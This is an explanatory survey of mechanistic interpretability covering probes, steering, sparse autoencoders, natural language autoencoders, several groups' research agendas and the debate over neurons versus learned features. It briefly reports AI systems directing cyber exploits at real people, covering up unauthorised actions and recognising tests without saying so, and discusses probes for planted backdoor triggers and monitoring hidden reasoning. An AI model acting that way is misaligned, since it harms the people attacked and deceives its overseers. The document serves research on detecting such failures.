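# Open research questions in mechanistic interpretability, and how product goals shape them

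## What is mechanistic interpretability?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers record the numbers a network computes as it runs, change some of them, and use the results to work out which internal steps produce a given behaviour. This work is needed because nobody programs a modern AI model line by line. Developers design a training procedure that adjusts billions of numerical weights until the outputs are good, and the finished weights come with no explanation of what they do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals, such as controlling it more precisely.

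The present research programme began with the Circuits thread, a series of articles on image-recognition networks published in the online journal *Distill* from March 2020 to April 2021. The AI company Anthropic continued this work on language models in its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a running list of its interpretability papers. It published a mathematical framework in December 2021 and features extracted from a one-layer model in October 2023. In May 2024 it published the results of the same kind of extraction on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial product.

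### From tokens to activations

Most of this work concerns the transformer, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of *d* numbers, often several thousand) for each one. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that the model keeps for every token position. Each layer then adds to the total twice. An attention block brings in information from other positions, in language models only from earlier ones. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Leaving out a rescaling step, one layer computes

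h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h_next = h′ + MLP(h′).

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model uses these scores to pick the next token, appends it to the text and runs again. The vectors computed along the way are called activations, and they change with the input while the weights stay fixed. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so the vector at any depth equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier blocks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this additive structure as central because it lets researchers split a computation into contributions from separate parts.

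Anyone who holds the weights can reproduce all of this arithmetic exactly and still not know what it accomplishes, partly because the individual numbers in the residual stream have no fixed meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one can apply a random invertible transformation to word embeddings, undo it in the weights that follow, and get a model that behaves identically with completely different numbers inside. Neurons, the individual units inside an MLP, do have a fixed identity, but many of them respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads, the parallel units of an attention block, have the same problem. The algorithm may also be one that no person would think to look for. One small transformer learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) with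 a Fourier transform, and researchers recognised the method only afterwards.

### Features, superposition and circuits

Features are an alternative to neurons as the unit of study. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that a network represents internally, often as a direction in activation space. One feature might be "this text is in French". When a feature is a direction, the activation vector extends further along it the more strongly the feature is present, and the contributions of several features present at once add together. This definition is loose. Elhage and colleagues considered three versions and tentatively chose properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which activity along a feature should predict the concept, and changing that activity should change the behaviour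 that goes with the concept.

A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to each other. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. The smallest instructive example has three features in two dimensions. If the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is three arrows of length 1, W₁, W₂ and W₃, that point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, 120 degrees apart. To store the feature values x₁, x₂ and x₃, the network multiplies each arrow by its value and adds the results to get a point h. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of h with that feature's arrow and sets any negative result to zero (an operation called ReLU). In matrix form, the read-out is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where the columns of W are the arrows and b is a vector of adjustable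 constants, here zero.

Any two of the arrows have a dot product of −½, so each active feature lowers the readings of the other two by half its own strength. This is interference, and its effect depends on how many features are active.

| Values stored (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Reading before ReLU | Reading after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
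| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.75, 0, −0.75 | 0.75, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, ReLU removes the interference and the reading is exact. With two active at full strength, each reads as half strength. If one of the two is half as strong as the other, the weaker one reads as zero. Three equally strong features all read as zero.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often such collisions happen. If each feature is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, then only about one in twenty of the inputs that contain any feature contains two or more. At 50%, more than half do. Elhage and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained small networks to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it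 kept four, in opposite pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon raise each other's readings, so a slightly negative b helps to cut off the noise. Without the ReLU, the network is purely linear and never stores more features than it has dimensions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which gives every feature equal importance, also describes an intermediate regime in which directions overlap and the network still sacrifices some features.

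The number of *almost* perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a high-dimensional space can hold far more of them than a plane can. This makes superposition plausible in large language models, though it is still a hypothesis there.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out a particular behaviour. In the standard example, a circuit completes repeated sequences. Given the tokens A B C A B, many language models predict C, and two attention heads in different layers account for much of this prediction. The earlier head records at each position which token came just before it, so the position of C carries the information "preceded by B". At the second B, the later head (an induction head) attends to the position with that record and raises the score of the token there, which is C. The parts of this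 circuit are attention heads, but a circuit's parts can also be features.

### The main tools

A **probe** is a simple classifier that predicts one property from a model's activations. Researchers record the activation vector h at one layer for each of a set of labelled examples, such as sentences with positive and negative sentiment. They then fit a vector w and a constant b so that w·h + b is above zero for one class and below zero for the other. High accuracy means that the information can be read from that layer, but not that the model uses it. Activations can contain information that no later layer uses, and a probe can pick up something that merely correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech.

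**Steering** changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations, or subtracting one, while it runs. The activation h becomes h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength. Researchers often compute v as a difference of averages. For refusal, they take the average activation over prompts the model refuses and subtract the average over similar prompts it answers. Adding this vector makes the model refuse more often, and removing it makes refusals rarer.

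**Activation patching** tests whether a component matters for a given answer. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The capital of Italy is" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the model on "The capital of France is", replaces one component's activation with the saved one, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. If the score of "Paris" drops sharply relative to that of "Rome", the component carries information about the country. Repeating the swap across components, or across single connections between them, produces a list of candidates for a circuit.

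All three methods start from a property or behaviour that somebody has already chosen. A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) looks for features that nobody has specified. It is a small separate network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few items from a large dictionary, and it learns the dictionary too. In its basic form it consists of an encoder, a decoder and a loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

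- Encoder: z = ReLU(Eh + b)
- Decoder: ĥ = Dz + c
- Loss: L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here h is an activation with *d* numbers, taken from one chosen place in the model. E is a matrix with *m* rows, one per dictionary item, where *m* is usually several times *d*. The vector b holds *m* constants. The code z holds *m* numbers, each giving the strength of one dictionary item in h, and most of them are zero after training. The *m* columns of D are the dictionary items, each a direction in activation space. The vector c holds *d* constants, and ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of h. In the loss, ‖h − ĥ‖² is the sum of squared differences between the activation and its reconstruction, and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in z. The researcher picks the positive number λ, which sets how much accuracy to give up for a sparser code. Training adjusts E, b, D and c to lower the average loss over a large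 body of text.

The natural penalty would be the number of nonzero entries in z, but that count gives training no slope to follow, so the formula uses the sum instead. Researchers usually also hold each column of D at length 1. Otherwise the SAE could shrink z and lengthen the columns to match, which would lower the penalty without making the code any sparser. Even so, the penalty tends to make readings too small, and a popular variant drops it and keeps only the *k* largest entries. On the triangle above, a successful SAE would learn three columns, one per arrow, even though the space has two dimensions. The columns have no labels, so a person or a language model has to look at the texts on which an item is active and guess what it stands for. Researchers disagree about whether the items are the network's own units.

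A **transcoder** applies the same idea to a computation rather than to activations at one point in the model. It predicts an MLP's output from its input through a sparse layer, so its features describe what the MLP does. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature at one layer can also contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers. Researchers replace the MLPs with these features, add a correction for the remaining error, and fix the attention patterns at their values on one particular prompt. The resulting model is simple enough that they can calculate each feature's direct contribution to each later one. An **attribution graph** shows active features as nodes and their contributions as arrows, ending at the token the model predicted. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph doesn't show why the model attended where it did.

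An **activation verbaliser** is a language model that learns to describe its own or another model's activations in words. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls verbalisers a growing family of techniques. One branch, which includes Activation Oracles, answers free-form questions about an activation. These models are trained on questions whose answers researchers already know, for instance from the prompt that produced the activation, which limits the available training data.

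Natural language autoencoders do not need known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a short text, the other turns the text back into an activation, and training rewards the pair when the new activation closely matches the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the contrast with SAEs as ordinary English replacing the learned dictionary. The versions Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested recovered 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the text for the line break already mentioned a rhyme on "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in that text, converted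 both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. The steering worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The same text also mentioned a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the method, warns of such inventions and of the computation required, since the method generates hundreds of tokens for every activation.

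### Predicting, explaining and changing behaviour

People want at least three things from these tools, and success at one does not guarantee the others. One is predicting a model's behaviour, which doesn't require explaining it. Barez and colleagues describe a simple probe on a model with a planted trigger for bad behaviour. Its AUROC was above 99%, meaning an input with the trigger almost always scored higher than one without. The probe is accurate enough to use as an alarm, but it doesn't show how the trigger causes the behaviour.

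Steering can likewise change a model's behaviour without explaining it. A direction that makes a model refuse may not be the only place where the model represents refusal, and adding it may disturb other features while producing the refusal. An explanation identifies the steps that lead from input to output, as the account of the induction circuit does, and showing that it is true is a separate problem. Even a correct explanation may not give researchers a reliable way to control the behaviour, because networks often have several routes to the same output, and when a researcher disables one component, others can compensate.

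### Who does the work

The author lists of the two surveys give a fair picture of who works in the field. Sharkey and colleagues include staff from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, start-ups such as Goodfire and Leap Laboratories, nonprofits such as EleutherAI, FAR AI and METR, and universities including MIT, Harvard and Northeastern. Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, put their review together for the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. The 2026 survey has mostly university authors, including some from Oxford and Tel Aviv, along with researchers from the start-up Martian, the nonprofit LawZero and Anthropic. Companies can study their own unreleased models, while most other researchers depend on models with public weights and on tools that the companies share, such as Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for Google's open Gemma models, or the natural language autoencoders that Anthropic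 released for several open models.

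## Which unsolved questions do research teams name?

In December 2022 Neel Nanda, then an independent researcher, published a list of 200 concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability. Many were small enough for one newcomer with a small model. The lists that research teams have published since January 2025 are much shorter, and a single item can occupy a team for years. Five of them give enough detail to compare:

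- the 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues
- the research areas that Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in December 2025
- four complaints about the field from the start-up Martian
- the seven open problems in the November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues
- the priorities that Anthropic's interpretability team announced on 3 December 2026

### Who wrote the lists

The 2025 review has 29 authors from 18 organisations. Apollo Research compiled it for Schmidt Sciences and cautioned that it does not necessarily reflect the opinion of any one author or employer. Sharkey and colleagues published the journal version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in September 2025.

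Six of the 2026 survey's 27 authors list Martian as an affiliation, including the first author, Fazl Barez, who is also at Oxford. The acknowledgements name no funder. Martian describes itself as an interpretability company and published its complaints to explain what work its $1 million research prize would reward.

Employees wrote the other two lists about their own teams' work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), by Smith and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes the change of strategy behind their list. The team had moved from ambitious interpretability, which aims for a complete or near-complete account of how a network computes, to pragmatic interpretability, which starts from a practical safety problem and uses the simplest method that works. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar move at Anthropic.

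The five lists are not fully independent, because several people contributed to more than one. Jack Lindsey, Neel Nanda, Arthur Conmy and Bilal Chughtai all co-wrote the 2025 review, and the last three also wrote the DeepMind strategy post with five others. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI and Mor Geva of Tel Aviv University co-wrote both surveys. Nanda and Geva also gave Martian feedback on its text. A question may therefore appear on several lists partly because the same few people repeated it. But a change in priorities between 2025 and 2026 is more significant when some of the same people worked on both lists.

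Some large organisations are barely represented. No author of either survey gives OpenAI as an affiliation, and only one, Tom McGrath, gives Goodfire.

### What each list contains

Sharkey and colleagues sort the open problems they name into three groups. The first concerns methods. To reverse engineer a network, researchers split it into parts, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions. If a test fails, they have to revise either the descriptions or the split. Sharkey and colleagues see unsolved problems at all three steps. A second approach starts from a human concept and looks for the parts of the network that match it, as a probe does.

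Their second group of questions is about applying interpretability to monitor and control models, predict their behaviour, improve how they are built and run, and learn about the world from them. The last group is social and institutional, and includes how to turn technical results into something policymakers can use.

Google DeepMind's team works backwards from ways interpretability might reduce the danger from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work). Three of its eleven research areas follow directly from this approach: "model biology" (finding out what drove a model's behaviour), monitoring, and using a model's internal information to direct training.

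The team expects the other eight to be useful under many different assumptions about the future:

- explaining models that reason at length before they answer
- automating interpretability research
- the basic science of "AI psychology"
- finding good proxy tasks, which stand in for goals that nobody can test directly
- discovering unusual behaviours
- extracting patterns from large datasets
- comparing two versions of a model, known as model diffing
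- applying interpretability in products that people use

The team has already used language models to search transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's training for unusual behaviours, and found odd displays of emotion and signs that the model recognised tests.

Martian complains that interpretability is not truly mechanistic, not useful, incomplete and unable to scale. It says the field is not truly mechanistic because many published explanations rest on correlations and fail outside the examples that produced them. On usefulness, it cites comparisons in which simple methods beat elaborate ones at steering models or detecting harmful intent. Its example of incompleteness is a well-known circuit in GPT-2, an early language model, that explains how the model completes one sentence template with the right name but not how it resolves pronouns in ordinary text. On scale, it says detailed circuit analysis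 takes enormous effort even on tiny models.

Barez and colleagues pose seven problems, which come down to these questions:

- When does anyone need a mechanistic explanation, if other methods could guarantee safety?
- How can researchers compare methods that pursue different goals, without accepted benchmarks?
- How can methods become more complete, cheaper on large models, and robust to unfamiliar inputs and to models that adapt to them?
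- What can knowledge of a mechanism contribute to alignment, when it leaves open what a model should value?
- If several descriptions fit the same behaviour, is only one of them true?
- Does a simplified stand-in for a model, such as a set of SAEs or transcoders, use the same mechanisms as the model?
- Do the methods and findings carry over to networks other than transformers?

They call evaluation methods and safety benchmarks the most pressing of the field's open problems.

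Anthropic's list has the shortest time horizon. Lindsey describes work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team's two applied priorities are detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. The team also continues basic research on how models think and how they generalise from their training.

### Where the lists agree

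In the table, "yes" means a list includes a heading or an item on the question. For Barez and colleagues, the list is only the seven open problems, because the survey as a whole touches on nearly everything. For Anthropic, the list is the main priorities just described. A dash does not mean the authors consider a question unimportant.

| Question | Sharkey and colleagues, Jan 2025 | Google DeepMind, Dec 2025 | Martian | Barez and colleagues, Nov 2026 | Lindsey for Anthropic, Dec 2026 |
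|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What are the right units for describing a network? | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| How can researchers show that an explanation is true? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| How can they explain a long chain of reasoning? | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Why did a model misbehave? | – | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Can internal signals reveal bad behaviour as it happens? | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |
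| How does training shape behaviour? | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| How much of the research can AI do? | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Do methods and findings carry over to other models? | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| How can the results serve policy and oversight? | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| What can people learn about the world from a model's internals? | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| When is mechanistic understanding necessary? | – | – | – | Yes | – |
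| How can it help to specify what a model should value? | – | – | – | Yes | – |

The most common question, on four of the five lists, is how to show that an explanation is true. The teams set different standards for this. Martian wants tests on networks whose mechanism is already known, and direct comparisons with simple baselines such as prompting. DeepMind's team asks for enough evidence to support a hypothesis about one incident, and does not try to prove that a model is aligned in general.

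The two company teams share three questions: why a model misbehaved, how to catch bad behaviour as it happens, and how training shapes behaviour. Martian and the two surveys list the choice of units and the transfer of results to other kinds of model, which neither company team lists. One likely reason is that the company teams work next to people who have to decide whether a particular model is safe to release. Those people need an answer about one model soon, and gain less from a theory that covers all networks.

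Transfer across architectures matters more to researchers who cannot choose which architecture the industry will use. Barez and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models, which replace each large MLP with many small ones, called experts. For each token, a router selects a few experts and combines their outputs. This complicates activation patching, because changing an early activation may cause a later router to select different experts, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the changed activation from the effect of the switch. Routing also enlarges the search for circuits, since a router that picks 8 experts out of 256 has about 410 trillion possible selections in a single layer.

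Other designs lack features that the standard tools rely on. Mamba, for instance, has no standard attention. It carries information forward in a hidden state that it updates with each token, so researchers have to work out how that state stores information and how to trace an effect through each update. Diffusion language models produce many tokens at once and refine them over several rounds, whereas many interpretability experiments measure changes in the next token. Researchers have nonetheless adapted steering vectors, knowledge editing and circuit analysis methods to other architectures, with varying success.

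### Questions on a single list

Only DeepMind's team lists long chains of reasoning separately, and it considers the subject extremely neglected. Martian mentions them as one example of where methods do not scale. Anthropic raises a related concern about reasoning that a model never writes down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

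Only the 2025 review gives a separate heading to learning about the world from a model's internals, which it calls "microscope AI". Sharkey and colleagues reason that a model that outperforms every human-designed tool in some science must represent something people do not yet know. Biologists might therefore learn something about how proteins fold from a model that predicts protein structures well, if they could read what it has learned. Success would not depend on whether the model is dangerous, which may explain why teams that now focus on safety do not list this topic.

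Only Barez and colleagues ask whether the field is necessary. They acknowledge that activations can expose a hidden backdoor that behavioural tests miss. But better training may make such backdoors harder to plant, and further improvements could remove other failures that now require looking inside the model. Researchers have not agreed on whether that will happen. Barez and colleagues expect mechanistic analysis to remain indispensable in the near term because it can diagnose failures that behavioural tests miss. They also note that much of the field assumes understanding a model makes it safer, and that this assumption is largely untested.

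Better tools would not settle their question about values. Someone who understands the circuit behind a model's refusals can inspect and change it, but can't learn from it which requests the model ought to refuse.

### What dropped out between 2025 and 2026

The largest change concerns the goal of completely reverse engineering networks. Anthropic's team spent years trying to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these work together, but Lindsey writes that its priorities "have shifted substantially" over the past year. Anthropic now says that the team's early work mapped the mechanisms inside models, and that the team increasingly applies its methods to find out why real models behave as they do.

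Lindsey cites recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems directed cyber exploits at real people and systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and what in its situation drove the decision. Lindsey also expects outputs and written reasoning to become less informative as models do more of their thinking internally, which would make monitoring activations more urgent.

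The question of units has outlasted the goal of complete understanding. Martian still lists it, as do Barez and colleagues, and people at Anthropic are still working on it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested single neurons as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search and usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The work combines an old question with a practical test, so a change in a team's priorities can alter how people study a question without ending the research. Martian doubts that superposition is the main obstacle and suggests that the field may have focused on the wrong mathematical problem.

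None of the four later lists includes learning about the world from models. That is weaker evidence of a change than Lindsey's direct statement, because a review tries to cover a whole field, while a team's list leaves out whatever the team does not plan to do. Policy uses are missing from the two company lists, but Martian wants tools that regulators, company boards and safety teams could use to question developers and check their answers.

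Some questions became more prominent. Both company teams now prioritise investigating real misbehaviour, which has no heading in the 2025 review. Barez and colleagues listed the faithfulness of stand-in models as a separate open problem, because a stand-in can reproduce a model's output through different computations and so contain circuits that the model lacks.

### Anthropic's 2027 target

Most of the lists set no deadline, but Anthropic set one for a single goal in April 2025. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The headline of Gülen's (2025) report on the goal, *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, overstates it, since a method can detect a fault without decoding the network that has it.

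In a separate, longer-term prediction, Amodei expected an "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035), meaning a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced models. The long-run aim is a scan with a high probability of finding many kinds of problem, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users get around a model's safeguards. He also wanted Anthropic to seek a commercial advantage from interpretability in industries that place a high value on explanations for decisions.

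The essay does not specify how to measure the 2027 target. To score it, someone would need a set of problems known from other evidence, then count how many of them interpretability tools find and how often the tools raise a false alarm. If auditors plant 20 faults in a set of models and their tools find 15, the detection rate for planted faults is 75%, but the rate for faults that arise in ordinary training could be much higher or lower.

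In 2025 the evidence was limited. Amodei described an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several others tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Anthropic had also identified over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. By those figures, the company had found about 3% of the concepts at most.

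By late 2026 interpretability had become a regular part of Anthropic's safety testing. In an October update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of company goals, Anthropic reports that all its recent system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks, include evidence from interpretability. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this, and other methods supported these findings. They also ran a benchmark in which AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the autoencoders outperformed the baselines and could succeed even without access to the data that had made the model misaligned.

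These results show that the tools catch some important problems, but they do not measure the share of a model's problems that the tools catch, and the target depends on that share. A planted fault is also an easier test in one respect, because investigators know there is something to find.

None of the dated goals in Anthropic's October roadmap concerns interpretability. The closest was to keep Claude's behaviour in line with its constitution, Anthropic's published account of the principles it wants Claude to follow. An earlier version of the roadmap gave that goal a target date of 1 October 2026, but on 19 October the company retired it in its current form to reflect on which goals are most effective for alignment. Anthropic had tested its arguments about alignment on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known trait, but less extensively than it had intended.

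The 2027 target therefore remains open. Anthropic has less than four weeks left if "by 2027" means before the year begins, and almost thirteen months if it means before the year ends.

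## What are the right units for describing a network?

A circuit diagram is made of parts connected by arrows, and it can't be clearer than its parts. If one part is active on both French text and opening brackets, an arrow from it to a later part doesn't show whether the French or the bracket mattered. Researchers therefore have to choose units before they trace circuits.

Any activation vector can be split into parts in endlessly many ways, so arithmetic alone can't determine the right units. For example, the point (3, 1) is three steps along one axis and one along the other, but it is also exactly two steps of (1, 1) plus one step of (1, −1). To choose between such splits, researchers need evidence about which parts the later layers use, whether a short description of a part predicts when it is active, and how many parts it takes to account for an output. The main candidates are SAE features,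 single neurons, curved structures in activation space, and components of the weights.

### SAE features

The case for SAEs depends on the superposition hypothesis. If it is right, an SAE should recover the network's own features, and roughly the same ones regardless of dictionary size or random seed. SAEs fall short of this in several ways.

Some dictionary items are dead, meaning they are never active after training. Anthropic's largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million items, and about 65% of them were dead on a sample of 10 million tokens. Training doesn't correct an item that is never active, so it rarely recovers by itself. Dead items waste computation but don't mislead anyone. The other faults affect the items that researchers use.

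Splitting happens when researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations and several narrower items replace a broad one. In Anthropic's 2023 work on a one-layer model, a small dictionary had one item for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, and a larger one had three, including one for letters and one for digits. Splitting would be harmless if it stopped at some natural level of detail, but researchers have not found one with SAEs. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained a second SAE on the dictionary of a first, and it broke an item for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

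The penalty on active items causes absorption. Suppose a network represents the word "snake" as s + n, where s is a direction for "starts with S" and n is a direction for "snake", both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. An SAE with a separate item for each direction needs strengths of 1 and 1, so the penalty is 2λ. An SAE with a merged item, (s + n)/√2, needs a single strength of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ with an equally exact reconstruction. Training therefore favours a "snake" item that also carries the first letter, while the "starts with S" item stays at zero on "snake". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) documents such gaps. A safety monitor that relied on one item could have the same gaps, and reading the texts on which the item is active would not reveal them.

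The most direct evidence against treating dictionary items as the network's own units is that they vary between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. Two dictionaries of 131,000 items, trained on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their features. Barez and colleagues also list duplication, where several items represent nearly the same thing.

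SAEs also lose part of the activation. According to *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at a single layer of a language model usually makes the model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq suspected that readers underrate this damage because most papers report the model's loss on a linear scale, where a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks no worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, although it is far harder to reverse. Neel Nanda broadly agreed but noted that converting loss into computing power is difficult to do well.

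Readable labels are weak evidence that an SAE has found real units. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that SAEs and several other methods can produce plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

### DeepMind's test of SAEs

An imperfect dictionary might still be useful. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025) by trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. The team trained probes on one set of prompts, then tested them on new prompts of the same kind and on unfamiliar kinds, including jailbreaks, which disguise a request to get around a model's safeguards.

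An ordinary probe, which reads all the numbers in an activation, was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that read a single SAE item could not fit the training examples. A probe that read about 20 items fit those examples and did well on new prompts of the familiar sort, but it was clearly worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar ones. SAEs trained specially on chat data closed about half of that gap. An ordinary probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation also did worse on unfamiliar prompts, so the SAE had evidently lost some of the information about harmful intent.

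The team then made basic research on SAEs a lower priority but kept them as a tool. Its test favoured probes in one respect, because the researchers already knew which concept they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. SAEs are more useful when nobody knows what to look for. The team found them helpful for debugging datasets, where an unexpected active item can expose a quirk in the examples.

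### The return to neurons

A neuron is a unit that the network already has. An MLP with *n* neurons adds the following vector to the residual stream:

MLP(h) = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

Each w is a fixed vector, and each a is one neuron's activation, a single number that depends on the input. Researchers don't need a second model to find these units, and the sum has no reconstruction error. If neurons are the right units, a modest number of them should account for each behaviour, and people should be able to describe what each one does.

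Early evidence suggested that individual neurons are often poor units. The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, an OpenAI project found only about 1.7% of language model neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The same year, Anthropic scored the neurons of its one-layer model for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0.

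Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reopened the question with a direct comparison of different kinds of units. They gave Llama 3.1 8B unfinished sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars" and measured how strongly it preferred "have" to "has". For each kind of unit, they ranked the units by importance on 300 sentence pairs, kept the top ones, and set the rest to their average values. They then measured how much of the preference remained on 40 new pairs.

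Neurons had looked bad in earlier comparisons partly because researchers measured the MLP's output vector, which already mixes the contributions of all the neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the activations a₁ to aₙ instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating importance closed the remaining gap with SAEs. This method replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations that hold for one input, but the final tests used the original model. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the preference almost perfectly, and without them it almost disappeared.

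They also traced how the instruction-tuned version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The method picked out 257 neurons for this question. The researchers chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling the activations of five groups changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing the strength of one neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state.

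The groups match those Anthropic found in a different model with cross-layer transcoders, which suggests that neurons can replace transcoders for some purposes, without the extra training. But people chose the 23 neurons by hand, and Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### "Already clean"

The debate reached a wide audience in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of the interpretability start-up Goodfire published a 26,000-word essay attacking a view he had helped to establish. He had co-authored the article that introduced superposition to the field and started the OpenAI project that found so few interpretable neurons. Goodfire had also once offered an interface for steering Llama 3 with SAEs, described in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, but had deprecated it by February 2026.

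Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the classic examples. On his new reading, the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. If he is right, the neuron should also respond to that shape in pictures with neither a cat nor a car, which others can check.

The original example of superposition was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Researchers thought the network was storing the car feature there for later use, but Cammarata says no later neuron uses that combination of neurons, and he knows of no second published circuit like it. He blames the confusing last layer of InceptionV1 on flaws in its architecture and on weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with size and training data unchanged, he judged 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.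 He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that a single neuron covered many kinds of car in the smaller ones, while separate neurons covered specific kinds in the larger ones.

In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Much of the remaining mixture comes from what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron develops new roles that branch from its earlier one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

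That example also shows why the 90% figure is hard to interpret. The phrase and the letters share a history, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might call them unrelated. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on the threshold researchers set for weak activations and on what they count as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He presents the number as a rough guide and the essay as a working hypothesis.

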